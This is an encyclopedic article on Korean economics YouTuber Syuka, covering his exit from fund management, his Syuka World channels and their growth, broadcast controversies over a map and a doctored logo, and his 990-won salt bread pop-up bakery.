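# Syuka: from fund manager to host of Syuka World

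## From fund manager to full-time YouTuber

Syuka (슈카) is the stage name of Jeon Seok-jae, a South Korean broadcaster who explains economics, finance and current affairs on the YouTube channel Syuka World (슈카월드). English-language articles often spell the name "Shuka". Before YouTube he worked as a fund manager, investing money pooled from many clients. He left his job in 2019. By January 2026 the channel had 3.65 million subscribers, according to Asia Economy's *"I Never Mocked, It's a Remarkable Feat"... Shuka Addresses KOSPI 5000 Controversy*. South Korea has about 52 million people. He also appears with other hosts on a second channel, Money Comics.

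### The finance job and how it ended

Little is documented about Syuka's finance career. Park, in *[KOSPI 3300 Approaching] From Subscribing and Setting Alerts for 'Blue-Chip Stocks'* (June 2021), identifies him as a former fund manager at Samsung Asset Management, the Samsung group's fund-management company, but gives no years, job titles or other employers. Joo, in *[N Job Seekers Are Coming] 'Million YouTuber' Kim Daeri Is Not Guilty* (April 2021), describes how he quit but doesn't name his employer. Both articles appeared in the business daily Asia Economy. Samsung Asset Management may well have been the firm he quit in 2019, but neither reporter says so, and he could have changed firms before then.

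Park's article is good evidence that Syuka managed money at a large firm, but neither reporter says when he entered the industry, what kind of fund he ran or how it performed. These details matter a little more for him than for most entertainers, since people listen to him on markets partly because he was a fund manager.

Syuka started the channel while he was still a salaried employee. Joo calls him a former "salaried YouTuber" but does not date the first video. According to Joo, the trouble began when he started to become known. His employer disliked his having two jobs. It reportedly told him that YouTube work was grounds for severe discipline and forced him to resign. In the next sentence, Joo writes that Syuka resigned voluntarily in 2019. Both can be true, since a person who quits under threat of discipline has still formally resigned. Joo hedges the account of the pressure with "reportedly"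 and includes no reply from the company, so it is probably closest to Syuka's side of the story.

The channel's size on the day he left is unclear. Park puts it at around 400,000 subscribers at the beginning of 2020, a large audience for a channel that had been a sideline within the previous year or so.

### Korean law on side jobs

Joo used the case to open an explainer on "N-jobbers", a Korean label for people who hold several jobs at once. The lawyers and researchers in it mostly side with the employee on whether an employer can punish someone for having another job.

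Employers who object to a second job tend either to restrict outside work in the employment rules or contract, or to discipline the employee for something like neglect of duty. These restrictions either forbid outside work or require a superior's approval for it. A common wording bars employees from any profit-making activity outside the company. Kang Sung-hoe, a labour attorney in the legal office of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, told Joo that many workers ask for advice only after their employer has disciplined them or convened a disciplinary committee.

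Jeong Jong-cheol, a lawyer at the firm Kim & Chang, considers a total ban void because Article 15 of the constitution gives every citizen the freedom to choose an occupation. Joo also cites Article 17, which protects private life. Courts had already moved in this direction twenty years earlier. A ruling of 15 February 2001 allowed dismissal only if a side job breaches the employee's duty of loyalty or good faith so badly that, by ordinary social standards, the employment cannot continue. (The English version of Joo's article says "dismissed without cause", which makes sense only as a mistranslation of dismissal *with* just cause.) On 24 July of the same year, the Seoul Administrative Court held that running another business falls within an employee's personal abilities and private life, so an employer acts unfairly if it completely bans side jobs that disturb neither order in the company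 nor the employee's work.

The Ministry of Employment and Labor adopted that formula almost word for word in a 2017 administrative interpretation, applying it to side jobs that are part of an employee's private life outside working hours. Under the ministry's interpretation, it is unfair to discipline an employee merely for having a second job.

A ban on side jobs can still be enforceable in some cases. Namgung Jun, a senior researcher at the Korea Labor Institute, told Joo that the employer must then prove either that the side job interfered with the main job or that it damaged the company's reputation. A company can threaten any employee with a blanket clause in its rule book, but it needs evidence of harm to win a dispute.

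If Syuka's employer objected only to his having a YouTube channel, the 2001 rulings and the 2017 interpretation supported him. But an asset manager has a better argument than most employers. Clients could mistake an employee's remarks about the market for the firm's own view, and a careless broadcast could embarrass the firm in a way that a cookery channel could not. Joo does not report that the company made this argument or identify any specific harm. Joo also mentions no proceeding in which a court or labour tribunal considered the question. Syuka resigned, and a resignation normally leaves no disciplinary decision to challenge.

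Joo's interviewees described the law this way in April 2021. Kang wanted the government to issue guidelines on side jobs, and pointed to Japan, which rewrote its model employment rules in 2018 to permit and encourage them.

### Sandbox and Syuka Friends

In 2019 Syuka also signed an exclusive contract with Sandbox Network, a multi-channel network that handles production support, copyright, promotion and advertising for YouTubers in return for a share of revenue. In December of that year he founded his own company, Syuka Friends. Syuka's own later statement gives only the year of the Sandbox contract, so the exact order of events in 2019 is unclear. The order matters because an exclusive deal with an agency makes a channel look much more like a second job than a hobby.

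He made that statement on 31 August 2024, when he announced on the channel's community board that the contract had ended and thanked Sandbox for five years of work. Asia Economy's *Shuka World, You Too... KwakTube Leaves Sandbox Following PaniBottle* predicted that he would operate through Syuka Friends from then on. Syuka Friends had already existed for nearly all of the Sandbox contract, so he did not have to build a business from nothing to leave.

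Dotty (Na Hee-sun), who made videos about games, and Lee Pil-sung, a former Google manager, founded the agency Sandbox Network in 2015. It became one of the three largest networks in the country, along with DIA TV and Treasure Hunter. In June 2023, Sandbox reported having 300 affiliated creator teams with 250 million subscriptions between them, an average of roughly 830,000 per team. Three months later, Syuka World had 2.77 million subscribers, more than three times that average but only about one percent of the total.

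By that measure, no single departure could ruin the agency. But in 2024 it had a problem with leading creators leaving in quick succession. Syuka was the third, after the travel YouTubers Kwaktube and Panibottle. Kwaktube moved to another agency, SM C&C, while Panibottle continued without one. Asia Economy saw an industry-wide pattern in which creators use a network while they are growing and leave once they have money and fame. DIA TV had gone from about 1,400 affiliated creators in the early 2020s to around 600.

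The financial effect of Syuka's departure on Sandbox is harder to determine. KED Global's *Sandbox Network pursues corporate restructuring to dig out of red* (2022) mentions that Sandbox, competing for talent, gave its creators all the revenue from AdSense, the system through which YouTube pays channels for advertisements on their videos. If Syuka's contract had the same terms, Sandbox lost no AdSense income when he left. It would have lost its cut of sponsorships and other deals sold on the strength of his name, plus some of its appeal to advertisers and to younger creators choosing an agency. It would also have shed some costs. Daum's *Money-losing MCNs face reality and start restructuring* mentions a job advertisement that Sandbox posted for the Syuka World channel in March 2022, which suggests that the agency was prepared to pay for staff to work on it.

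Sandbox's difficulties began long before Syuka left. Its sales rose from 60.8 billion won in 2019 to 89.9 billion in 2020 and 113.7 billion (about 85 million US dollars) in 2021, but its losses rose faster, from 7.2 billion won in 2020 to 12.1 billion in 2021. A company spokesperson quoted by Daum blamed over-expansion during an optimistic period. In November 2022, nearly two years before Syuka left, Sandbox announced a restructuring that would close its e-sports arm and sell a branded-goods division. The workforce shrank from 550 to 300.

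Revenue was 102.8 billion won in 2023, and Venture Square's *샌드박스네트워크, 창립 10주년… '디지털 콘텐츠 IP기업'으로 도약*, an article on the agency's tenth anniversary, puts it at about 66 billion in 2024. These figures don't show that losing Syuka caused the drop. He was under contract for eight months of 2024, and the later figure follows the Korean version of international accounting rules, which the earlier one may not. The accounting rules used may determine whether money passed on to creators counts as revenue, so changing them can greatly alter an agency's reported revenue without any change in the business.

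Sandbox has meanwhile tried to depend less on advertising. In Venture Square's *Sandbox Network CEO Pil-Sung Lee, "Digital Content, IP is Now the Key"*, Lee describes a move into intellectual property in children's content, games and entertainment. An agency that owns characters and games keeps them even if its creators leave when their contracts end. Lee no longer runs the company. Asia Economy's *Sandbox Network Transitions to Sole CEO System* reports that in January 2026 the board made Cha Byung-kon, a finance specialist who had joined as co-chief executive in 2024, the sole chief executive.

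### Subscribers and the retail investing boom

Syuka went full-time just before the South Korean stock market boomed. During 2020 and the first half of 2021, very large numbers of retail investors, people who trade with their own money, began buying shares. Koreans call them "ants", and the wave of buying became known as the Donghak Ant Movement, after a peasant uprising of 1894. The KOSPI, the country's main share index, passed 3,000 and was close to 3,300 by June 2021. The new investors wanted someone to explain what they were buying, and Park describes them learning from YouTube how to read company disclosures and what interest rates and exchange rates do.

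News reports give subscriber counts for the channel from that point on. The early counts come from Park and Joo, and the August 2024 count comes from Asia Economy's article on the Sandbox exit. Three others come from Asia Economy stories on other subjects, which mention the subscriber total only to identify him: *YouTuber Shuka Appointed as Financial Supervisory Service Financial Education Ambassador* (September 2023), *Economic YouTuber Shuka Mentions Martial Law Incident* (December 2024) and *Emphasizes 'Simple Mistake, Will Assign Dedicated Reviewer'* (October 2025). The monthly gain is the increase since the row above divided by the months elapsed.

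| Date | Subscribers | Average monthly gain since previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2020 | about 400,000 | – | Park |
| April 2021 | 1.46 million | 68,000 | Joo |
| June 2021 | 1.55 million | 47,000 | Park |
| September 2023 | 2.77 million | 46,000 | Asia Economy |
| August 2024 | 3.36 million | 50,000 | Asia Economy |
| December 2024 | 3.45 million | 28,000 | Asia Economy |
| October 2025 | 3.6 million | 15,000 | Asia Economy |
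| January 2026 | 3.65 million | 13,000 | Asia Economy |

YouTube rounds the public subscriber totals of channels this size to the nearest 10,000 or so, which makes growth rates over the shorter intervals rough. Rates over longer periods are more reliable. The channel gained about 46,000 subscribers a month from April 2021 to September 2023, about 50,000 a month from then until August 2024, and about 17,000 a month from August 2024 to January 2026.

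Park attributes the near-quadrupling between the start of 2020 and June 2021 to the influx of small investors. The timing fits, and a rival channel, SamproTV, grew from about 100,000 subscribers to 1.42 million in the same eighteen months. The two programmes are quite different but cover the same subject, so a surge of interest in that subject is a likely explanation for the growth of both.

The stock market boom is still only a possible cause of the channel's growth. Syuka had left his job and joined an agency in 2019, so the boom arrived just as he gained the time and support to make more videos, and subscriber totals can't separate those effects. Park also credits his knack for making difficult economics entertaining. The KOSPI lost about a quarter of its value in 2022, yet over the 29 months that include that slump, the channel gained subscribers at about two thirds of the boom-time rate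 on average, and slightly faster the year after. Perhaps the boom brought people in and the programme, which covers much besides shares, kept them and their friends. Monthly subscriber counts would help identify the cause, as would a survey asking subscribers why they came.

Park's article gives Syuka World more than 800 videos with an average of 424,200 views each, which would make about 340 million views, but it puts the total at 207 million. Its total for SamproTV, 348 million, fits Syuka World almost exactly, so the two totals may have been swapped.

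The sharp slowdown in the table looks more like an audience nearing its natural size than the result of the break with Sandbox in August 2024. One Korean in fifteen already follows the channel, so fewer people are left to win over, and an established channel depends less on an agency to be found. Growth also kept slowing through 2025, more than a year after the contract ended. Still, the slowdown began right after the break, and losing the agency's promotion could have contributed.

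## The live broadcasts, the second channel and the co-hosts

Syuka regularly broadcasts live on Syuka World. He talks through recent news with maps, logos and other images on screen while viewers comment in the chat. His second channel has a weekly timetable of live shows, most of them about the stock market.

### Preparing and running a live broadcast

Syuka has explained parts of his production process after making mistakes. In July 2025 he showed a map that called the sea between Korea and Japan the "Sea of Japan", a name South Koreans reject in favour of "East Sea". *While Discussing Earthquake, Shuka World Shows 'Sea of Japan' Map by Mistake*, published in Asia Business Daily, the English edition of Asia Economy, reports his explanation. He said he had been working from Japanese sources and had checked his materials in advance, but switched to a more attractive map just before going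 on air. After another mistake that September, he said that a research team reviews the images first and that they then go through a second review.

The subjects are mostly recent news. Syuka discussed the martial law declaration of December 2024 about two days after it happened. The July 2025 broadcast was about an earthquake in Japan, and the September one was about the Trump administration's withdrawal from international organisations. He also takes up slower-moving subjects, such as the price of bread. He doesn't explain in his apologies how he chooses among these subjects.

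Both 2025 broadcasts fell on a Sunday, and he called the September one "this week's live broadcast", so he probably hosts a regular Sunday show. The martial law broadcast went out in the early hours of a Friday. Either the schedule has changed since then or he adds broadcasts when the news is big enough.

Syuka doesn't follow the chat while he is on air. A moderator manages it, and in July this arrangement made the mistake worse. Some viewers noticed the map during the broadcast and complained, and the moderator banned them from the chat for ten minutes. The moderator later explained that the bans were meant to calm things down. Syuka wrote that he had not known about them at the time. He called them wrong, took the blame and promised that fair criticism of his materials would no longer lead to a ban unless it was abusive.

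That fixes the unfairness to the viewers, but it doesn't ensure that Syuka hears about mistakes while he is live. A large live audience will often spot a wrong map faster than any research team, and he could have taken it down within minutes if someone had told him. His promise, as Asia Business Daily reports it, lets viewers keep complaining but gives nobody the job of telling him.

Recordings of the broadcasts stay on the channel unless he removes them, as he did after the martial law remark and the September mistake. The channel also has separate videos on single questions. The day after the September broadcast, the newest was one that Asia Business Daily's *Shuka Donates Another 30 Million Won Amid 'Ilbe Logo' Controversy* calls "35 Billion Dollars, Is Cash Payment Possible?". The figure is probably a mistranslation of 350 billion, the sum South Korea had agreed to invest in the United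 States under a tariff deal. The video could well be a segment cut from the broadcast, since it was posted within a day and both were about American policy. If so, the editors work fast and get a chance to catch mistakes that the live audience has already seen.

### Syuka World Comics and Money Comics

Syuka World Comics (슈카월드 코믹스) opened on 16 September 2021. By late June 2025 it had 1.17 million subscribers, 967 videos and 452 million views, according to *슈카월드 코믹스 YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), a page by vidIQ, which sells analytics to YouTubers. That works out at nearly five videos a week for almost four years, averaging about 468,000 views each, slightly more than Park's 2021 average for the main channel. In mid-2025 the second channel had about a third as many subscribers as the main one.

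The channel's own description promises economics that viewers come to understand while laughing their fill. It also gives the timetable:

| Live show | Time (Korea) |
|---|---|
| Stocks Now | Mondays and Fridays, 7 p.m. |
| US Stocks Now | Wednesdays, 9 p.m. |
| Cyber Bobusang | every other Tuesday, 9 p.m. |

The Monday and Friday shows air a few hours after regular trading ends on the Korean exchange at 3.30 p.m. The Wednesday show airs before the New York market opens at 10.30 or 11.30 p.m. Korean time, depending on the season. The Tuesday programme may be a shopping show, since its name refers to the *bobusang*, the travelling pedlars of old Korea, but the description gives no other clue.

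The channel's videos average 31 minutes. The timetable has three or four live shows a week, and the channel was posting just under five videos a week, so much of its output probably came from the live shows, in full or in excerpts. The contact address belongs to Syuka Friends.

vidIQ also estimates the channel's earnings, at 26,400 to 79,300 US dollars a month. This is much less informative than it looks. The daily figures show that the site multiplies views by a fixed range, from about 1.70 to 5.20 dollars per thousand. It has no access to the channel's accounts, and a calculation from views alone can't include sponsorship.

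Money Comics is very probably Syuka World Comics under a new name. The name Syuka World Comics was still in use in late June 2025, and by 1 October Syuka was appearing on a channel called Money Comics. In September 2026, CreatorDB's *Moneymoneycomics* (2026), a page in a database of online creators, put that channel at 1.44 million subscribers, up 20,000 in a month. Syuka World Comics would have reached almost exactly that number if it had grown by 19,000 a month from June 2025. The scale on CreatorDB's one-year chart starts at 1.2 million, roughly where Syuka World Comics should have been in September 2025, and a channel launched that summer is very unlikely to have been so large already.

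CreatorDB lists the same gain of 52,000 for the previous 90 days and the previous 365 days, so that part of the table probably rests on only three months of data. If the 365-day figure were right, the channel would have been at about 1.39 million a year earlier. Neither site records a change of name. The joining date on the Money Comics page on YouTube would show whether the channel was renamed, because a renamed channel keeps its original date.

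If they are the same channel, it has been growing faster than before and faster than the main channel was in late 2025. It also posts about twelve times a week by CreatorDB's count, up from fewer than five in June 2025, though some of these posts may be short clips.

Asia Business Daily names one co-host, the YouTuber Kim Seonghoe, who was on air with Syuka for the live broadcast of 1 October 2025. Neither vidIQ nor CreatorDB lists the presenters, so it is unclear whether Kim is a regular and how the hosts normally divide the work. That evening he mostly helped Syuka, who was under attack for showing an image from a far-right forum. Kim asked him, "Surely, you're not a member, right?" A hostile interviewer would have asked how the image got past two rounds of checks. Still, a co-host can interrupt Syuka, which nobody on air can do when he presents alone without reading the chat.

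### Making a subject easy

In September 2026 Syuka gave the K-pop group All Day Project a lesson in managing money. Its member Annie belongs to the third generation of the family behind Shinsegae, a large retail group. 홍 (2026), in *"재벌 3세한테 재테크를?"... 슈카 만난 올데이 프로젝트 애니 한마디에 빵 터진 이유*, reports that she got a laugh by saying that with 2.8 trillion won (around two billion US dollars), things would not end badly. The question in the headline is, roughly, who would teach personal finance to an heir of a *chaebol*, one of the family-controlled conglomerates that dominate Korean business.

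Her line sounds like a reply to the usual warning about lottery winners who end up broke. The joke suits an economics lesson because it depends on arithmetic. At 3 percent interest, 2.8 trillion won earns 84 billion won a year, or about 230 million a day, which is too much to spend by accident. A viewer with 28 million won in savings would earn 840,000 won a year at the same rate. The joke makes the effect of scale obvious, but it doesn't help with the smaller sum. The rest of a lesson has to cover how much the viewer saves, borrows and risks, which matters more at that scale.

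In the broadcast of 28 September 2025, Syuka used a simpler device for a harder subject, the American withdrawals from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, and the World Health Organization (WHO). He put up the two organisations' logos, which viewers will recognise even if they mix up the acronyms. But logos convey little else. They don't show, for example, that leaving the WHO takes a year's notice, so the United States was still formally a member that night. Syuka has to explain the subject aloud, while the picture holds people's attention. A picture used this way caused the trouble that evening, as one had in July.

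### The martial law remark

President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. Troops tried to enter the National Assembly, whose members voted to demand an end to martial law, and the government lifted it at 4.30 the next morning. In the early hours of 6 December, Syuka talked on air about the resignation of the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun. Asia Business Daily quotes him as saying of the president during the broadcast, "I hope he does well, finishes his term smoothly, and then steps down."

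Critics took this as a defence of Yoon. People who had watched the broadcast replied that Syuka was expressing a general hope that presidents complete their terms. He set the recording to private, and Asia Business Daily's report includes no explanation from him.

The argument is hard to settle because Korean has no word for "the" and does not need to mark plurals. The same sentence can be about this president or about presidents in general, and an English translator has to choose one. The defenders' reading is quite possible, and a remark with that meaning would be ordinary in a country where several former presidents have gone to prison.

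The timing was terrible, though. Six opposition parties had already submitted a motion to impeach Yoon and wanted a vote on 7 December, and his own party had decided on the 5th to oppose it. The country was arguing about whether Yoon should finish his term, so a wish that sounded bland in November had become one side's position that week. Someone would probably have caught the problem in a scripted programme, but a presenter who talks live late at night about events two days old will sometimes miss it. Hiding the recording made things worse for him, because people who had only read the quotation could no longer check the context that his defenders said would clear him.

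Some viewers already distrusted him. A July 2024 petition, signed by more than 1,000 people, asked KBS, the public broadcaster, to drop him from its lecture programme *Issue Pick, with Sam* and ban him permanently. The petitioner accused him of following one political camp's logic and playing down facts that favoured the other. KBS replied that Syuka World covers many subjects on which viewers may well disagree with him. It said it had reviewed his remarks on its own programme and found no serious reason to remove him. That was a reasonable basis for deciding whether to keep him on the programme, but it didn't address the complaint about his own videos.

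### The doctored logo

The WHO logo that Syuka showed on 28 September 2025 was a fake. In place of the world map it had the face of Roh Moo-hyun, president from 2003 to 2008, along with the outlines of a skate and a dog. Asia Business Daily traces it to Ilbe (short for Ilgan Best), a far-right forum whose users have mocked Roh for years, including after his death in 2009. Ilbe users also use the skate as a slur for people from the south-western Jeolla region, where fermented skate is a speciality.

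Viewers called it irresponsible to show an unchecked image to an audience of hundreds of thousands, especially less than three months after the map. The fake appeared near the top of Google's image results for the WHO logo, so a researcher in a hurry could have used it by mistake without visiting Ilbe. The television network SBS, a larger broadcaster, has made the same mistake. In 2013 it showed a Yonsei University logo with "Ilbe" worked into it, and in 2024 its YouTube news channel used a similar fake of Pusan National University's logo. SBS blamed Google image searches both times.

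Syuka apologised the next day in a comment under his newest video. He promised a three-step review and a staff member whose only job would be checking. He also pledged 30 million won to a Korean Red Cross campaign for the descendants of independence activists, the same sum and cause as after the map in July.

Syuka was angrier in the live broadcast with Kim on 1 October. "I have never in my life visited that site," he said. He said the materials team had made the mistake and that journalists were malicious to put "Ilbe" in headlines over it. Asia Business Daily also reports that he said he had thought about whether to continue as a YouTuber.

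His denial is believable, because the image search explains how the logo reached the screen and nothing reported about the case suggests he knew what it was. His objection to the headlines was also reasonable, since "Shuka Ilbe" hints that he was a member. But the viewers' main complaint was that nobody had checked the logo, which he had already admitted.

Translations of Syuka's apology disagree about whether his staff alone missed the fake. In one, the research team missed it in both rounds of review. In the other, the team missed it in the first round and Syuka missed it in the second. If the second is right, his remark on 1 October that it was the materials team's mistake leaves out his own part. In July he had called the map "100% my fault".

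The new review, a third check, should help, but it would not have caught the map, because Syuka changed that image after checking his materials in July. Taking logos from the organisation's own website and changing nothing after the last review would have covered both cases.

He announced a different sort of change, saying that the channel's motto had been political neutrality for ten years and that it would now follow journalism: "Right is right, wrong is wrong." (Ten years would date the channel to about 2015, well before he left his job.) He had been accused of bias in 2024 despite the motto, so he was understandably tired of it. But the dull part of journalism, finding out where an image came from before using it, would have kept both pictures off the screen, and too much neutrality was not the reason they were shown.

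## The 990-won bakery of 2025

Syuka opened a bakery between the map mistake of July 2025 and the fake logo of September. It grew out of *Ireon Sikbbang*, a series on his second channel, Syuka World Comics, about why Korean bread costs so much. The title means roughly "this loaf of bread", but *sikbbang*, the word for a white loaf, is also a polite stand-in for a swear word. In the series he examined labour and ingredient costs, helped bake on camera and then announced a shop, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Shuka World's 990 KRW Salt Bread Sparks Debate*. In a video on 28 August he said he wanted to see whether prices would come down if he made the bread himself, or whether bakers had no choice but to charge what they did.

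ETF Bakery opened two days later as a temporary pop-up shop in Seongsu-dong, a fashionable part of eastern Seoul. Syuka's partner was Glow Seoul, a company that designs commercial spaces and brands and has annual sales of about 70 billion won. The name is a joke about exchange-traded funds, baskets of investments that people can buy and sell like a single share. Officially, ETF stands for "Express Trade Farm", after Glow Seoul's plan to buy ingredients directly from farms.

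The shop sold 35 kinds of bread and cake. Salt bread (a buttery roll with salt on top), plain bagels and baguettes cost 990 won each, or about 70 US cents. Most bakeries charged around 3,000 won for salt bread. A white loaf or a fig bagel cost 1,990 won, a baguette with pollack roe 2,450, a truffle ciabatta 3,490 and a peach cake 18,900.

About 700 people came on the first weekend. The following Monday, a reporter for The Asia Business Daily arrived at 10.20 a.m. and found about 100 groups ahead of her (*"It's Amazing How Cheap It Is"... Consumers Cheer for '990-Won Salt Bread'*). Staff closed the morning waiting list at 10.50, ten minutes before opening, and she got in at 12.15. Customers could buy five items each on weekdays and three at weekends, and most bought the maximum. The pollack-roe baguettes and a 3,490-won ciabatta sold out early along with the plain baguettes, so people weren't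 queuing only for the 990-won items.

### Why Korean bread is expensive

Glow Seoul's chief executive, Yoo Jungsoo, explained the project on his YouTube channel. The Asia Business Daily's *The Secret Behind the 990-Won Salt Bread* summarises his explanation under ingredients, labour and overheads.

Among ingredients, Yoo singled out milk and eggs. He said milk cost more than twice as much in Korea as in other advanced countries, and blamed a protected dairy industry and a government ban on selling below a set price. Milk and egg prices can explain only a little of the price of plain bread. By weight, the ingredients Korean bakeries use are 63.5 percent flour, 7.5 percent eggs and 1.9 percent milk, according to *K-푸드의 다음 축, K-베이커리* (2026), a study by the research institute of the accounting firm Samil PwC. Korea imports nearly all its flour, so the exchange rate and world grain prices matter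 more.

His argument about labour is better. Korean bakeries make many kinds of bread in small batches, each with its own dough and fermentation, which takes a lot of skilled work. Wages make up 28.7 percent of the cost of manufacturing bread, more than three times the average for Korean food manufacturing, and that figure excludes sales staff.

The overheads Yoo meant were mostly advertising. Koreans treat bread largely as a dessert, so bakeries have to tempt people into buying it. He added that franchise chains pay to ship frozen dough to their shops and bake it there. He left out rent, which Samil PwC puts at 8 to 20 percent of a bakery's sales.

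Bread prices in Korea did rise unusually fast, by 38 percent between 2020 and 2025, compared with 26 percent in Japan and the United States and 20 percent in France. It is less certain that Korean bread is the most expensive. Samil PwC puts a Korean loaf at 785 won per 100 grams and an American one at 584, but The Asia Business Daily reports that the American loaf costs more. Both put Japanese and French bread well below Korean bread in price. Samil PwC's comparison probably exaggerates the gap because its Korean figure is for a soft loaf made with a cooked flour paste, while its foreign figures are for ordinary white bread or baguettes.

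### How the shop reached 990 won

Yoo said the main saving came from labour. The bakers simplified how they shaped the bread, which is slow work by hand, and the shop spent less on packaging. He said they had not cut ingredient costs by much or compromised on quality. But the salt bread contained margarine as well as butter, and The Asia Business Daily's *How Was Shuka World's "990-Won Salt Bread" Possible?* lists this among the ways the shop lowered its costs. Some customers would call that a compromise, since butter is a large part of salt bread's appeal.

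Bakeries usually set prices by adding a percentage to the cost of each item, but Yoo had ETF Bakery add a fixed amount instead. The invented figures below compare a 50 percent markup with a fixed margin of 500 won.

| Cost of item (invented) | Price with 50% markup | Price with fixed 500-won margin |
|---|---|---|
| 400 won | 600 won | 900 won |
| 1,000 won | 1,500 won | 1,500 won |
| 2,000 won | 3,000 won | 2,500 won |

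Under the fixed margin, better ingredients raise the price only by what they cost, so expensive items become good value, but cheap ones don't. In the table, the 400-won item costs the customer more under the fixed margin than under the markup. The rule helps explain a truffle ciabatta at 3,490 won, but a salt bread at 990 won needs either very low costs or a very small margin. Yoo's example used a margin of 800 won, which would leave 190 won for the cost of a 990-won roll, so he probably chose the number only to illustrate the idea.

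The rule also means that unsold bread takes a larger share of the baker's margin. Samil PwC estimates that even a well-run bakery throws away 5 to 10 percent of what it bakes. If a baker makes ten of the items that cost 2,000 won each and sells nine at 3,000 won, the margin falls from 10,000 won to 7,000. At 2,500 won each, it falls by half, from 5,000 won to 2,500. A shop with a queue outside has little unsold bread, so this hardly affects it.

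### The bakers' objections

Independent bakers objected as soon as the prices came out. One told the Asia Business Daily that a salt bread cost 1,000 won to make, so selling 10,000 a day would not bring the price down to 990. Another, who started work at 4.30 every morning, said sales had plummeted over the past few days and that a customer had walked out after comparing the shop's prices with the YouTuber's.

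The first baker probably meant the cost of ingredients alone, or not much more, since a thousand won is a third of the usual price and Samil PwC puts ingredients at 25 to 40 percent of a bakery's sales. If so, this baker would lose money at 990 won before paying wages or rent. The baker blamed high distribution costs, which is close to what Syuka and Yoo said. Glow Seoul had tried to avoid those costs by buying from farms.

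The second baker's complaint is harder to assess. The paper reported it around the opening weekend, so most of the fall in sales would have come before ETF Bakery had sold much bread. One shop in Seongsu-dong also could not take many customers from bakeries elsewhere. But the videos could change what people across the country thought a roll should cost, as with the customer who walked out. One baker's account of a few days doesn't show how common that reaction was.

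The bakers also felt that the shop made them look greedy, and the profit figures support their complaint. The Fair Trade Commission, the country's competition regulator, put the average operating margin of bakeries at 6.3 percent in 2022, below coffee shops at 7.2 percent and chicken restaurants at 9.5 percent. At that margin, a baker who gave up all the profit on a 3,000-won salt bread would still have to charge about 2,800 won. A baker quoted in Daum's *Why is Korean bread the most expensive in Asia?* reports a higher margin of 15 to 18 percent, but even without that profit the bread would cost about 2,500 won.

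Choi Jiwoong, secretary-general of the Korea Bakery Association, told The Asia Business Daily that the price depends on labour, rent and whether the baker uses butter or margarine, and that customers with more refined tastes now avoid bakeries that use cheap ingredients. The queues somewhat weaken that last claim, because they suggest that many people will buy a roll made partly with margarine at a third of the price, at least once and when it has Syuka's name on it. One customer said she had worried that such cheap bread might contain Chinese ingredients, but bought it because she trusted Syuka.

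Many customers had little sympathy for the bakers. Online, some said that 3,000 won for a salt bread made even less sense than 990 won, and that a bakery that one pop-up could ruin should perhaps close. Others thought it unfair to criticize ordinary bakeries for not matching the low prices that a short event could afford. A student in the queue suggested 1,500 to 1,800 won as a reasonable price.

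On 2 September, Ha Tae-kyung, a former three-term lawmaker for the conservative People Power Party, called Syuka an innovator. The Asia Business Daily's *Ha Tae-kyung on '990 Won Salt Bread' Controversy* quotes him asking who would take the lead in innovation if people attacked every attempt. He was right that selling good bread cheaply is nothing to apologise for, but he assumed that Syuka and Yoo had found a better way to run a bakery. The bakers' whole case was that nobody could run an ordinary bakery like that.

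### Could an ordinary bakery charge 990 won?

In response to the charge that only a YouTuber could offer such prices, Syuka said the shop was not selling at a loss, but made a small profit on each item and sold up to 2,000 a day. That may well be true, but he did not say whether he had counted rent, the cost of fitting out the shop or his own time.

The average independent bakery is far smaller. Samil PwC's figures for 2023 work out at about 590,000 won in sales a day, or roughly 200 salt bread rolls at 3,000 won each. With ingredients at 1,000 won a roll, that leaves about 400,000 won a day for wages, rent and everything else. The figures include a few famous regional bakeries, so the typical shop sells less.

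If the same bakery copies ETF Bakery's 990-won price and cuts its ingredients to half of that, or 495 won a roll, selling 200 rolls leaves it 99,000 won a day. One person working eight hours at the 2025 minimum wage costs about 80,000 won, which leaves almost nothing for rent. To get back to 400,000 won, the bakery has to sell about 800 rolls, four times as many, which takes more ovens and more work from the staff. At 2,000 rolls a day, ETF Bakery would have had 990,000 won left, enough to pay a dozen people that wage before rent.

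A good baker on a busy street might manage 800, but most couldn't because there aren't enough customers. Korea has 54 bakeries for every 100,000 people and Japan has 10, yet the average Korean eats less than half as much bread as the average Japanese person. One bakery can quadruple its sales by taking customers from its neighbours, but all 28,000 can't do it unless Koreans eat several times as much bakery bread.

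The publicity matters as much as the volume. Yoo had named advertising as one of the reasons for high prices, and his shop got its advertising from a channel with 3.6 million subscribers. He admitted that he would not have considered the experiment without Syuka. Even so, the first weekend may not have reached the volume they needed. If 700 people bought three items each, the shop sold about 2,100 in two days, roughly half of what it could bake. (The 700 may count groups, in which case it sold more.)

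So the pop-up was a poor test of what a neighbourhood baker could charge. It is better evidence for the videos' argument that bread is expensive largely because so many small shops each make a little of everything. Supermarkets can go much further in selling a few products made in large volumes. That September, Lidl and Aldi were selling factory baguettes in France for 29 cents, about 470 won. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'Ultra-Low-Priced Bread' Spreads* quotes the head of the French bakers' confederation as saying that a factory could make 10,000 baguettes an hour and a baker 400 to 600 a day. The French bakers were as angry as the Korean ones, but the supermarkets, unlike the pop-up, could sustain their low price.

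### The apology, the closure and the second shop

Syuka apologised on air on 31 August, the day after the opening. He said he had thought people would be pleased with affordable bread and was sorry that it had not turned out that way. The Asia Business Daily's *"990 Won Salt Bread" Controversy* also quotes him as saying, "I have never criticized small business owners. I am a small business owner myself." He did own a company, Syuka Friends, though few bakers could promote a shop as he could. He was apologising more for the reaction than for anything he had done, which seems fair, but he might have foreseen that reaction. A customer who sees one roll at 990 won and another at 3,000 will conclude that the second is overpriced, even without watching a series about production costs.

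On 6 September the project announced that the shop would close after business the next day for a "period of reorganization". The Asia Business Daily's *Shuka World Halts 990-Won Bakery After Sparking Bread Price Debate, Announces "Reorganization"* quotes the notice, in which the project apologised for shortcomings in how the shop had operated and promised to come back in a more mature way. The notice did not specify whether the bakers' anger, the queues or something else had led to the closure.

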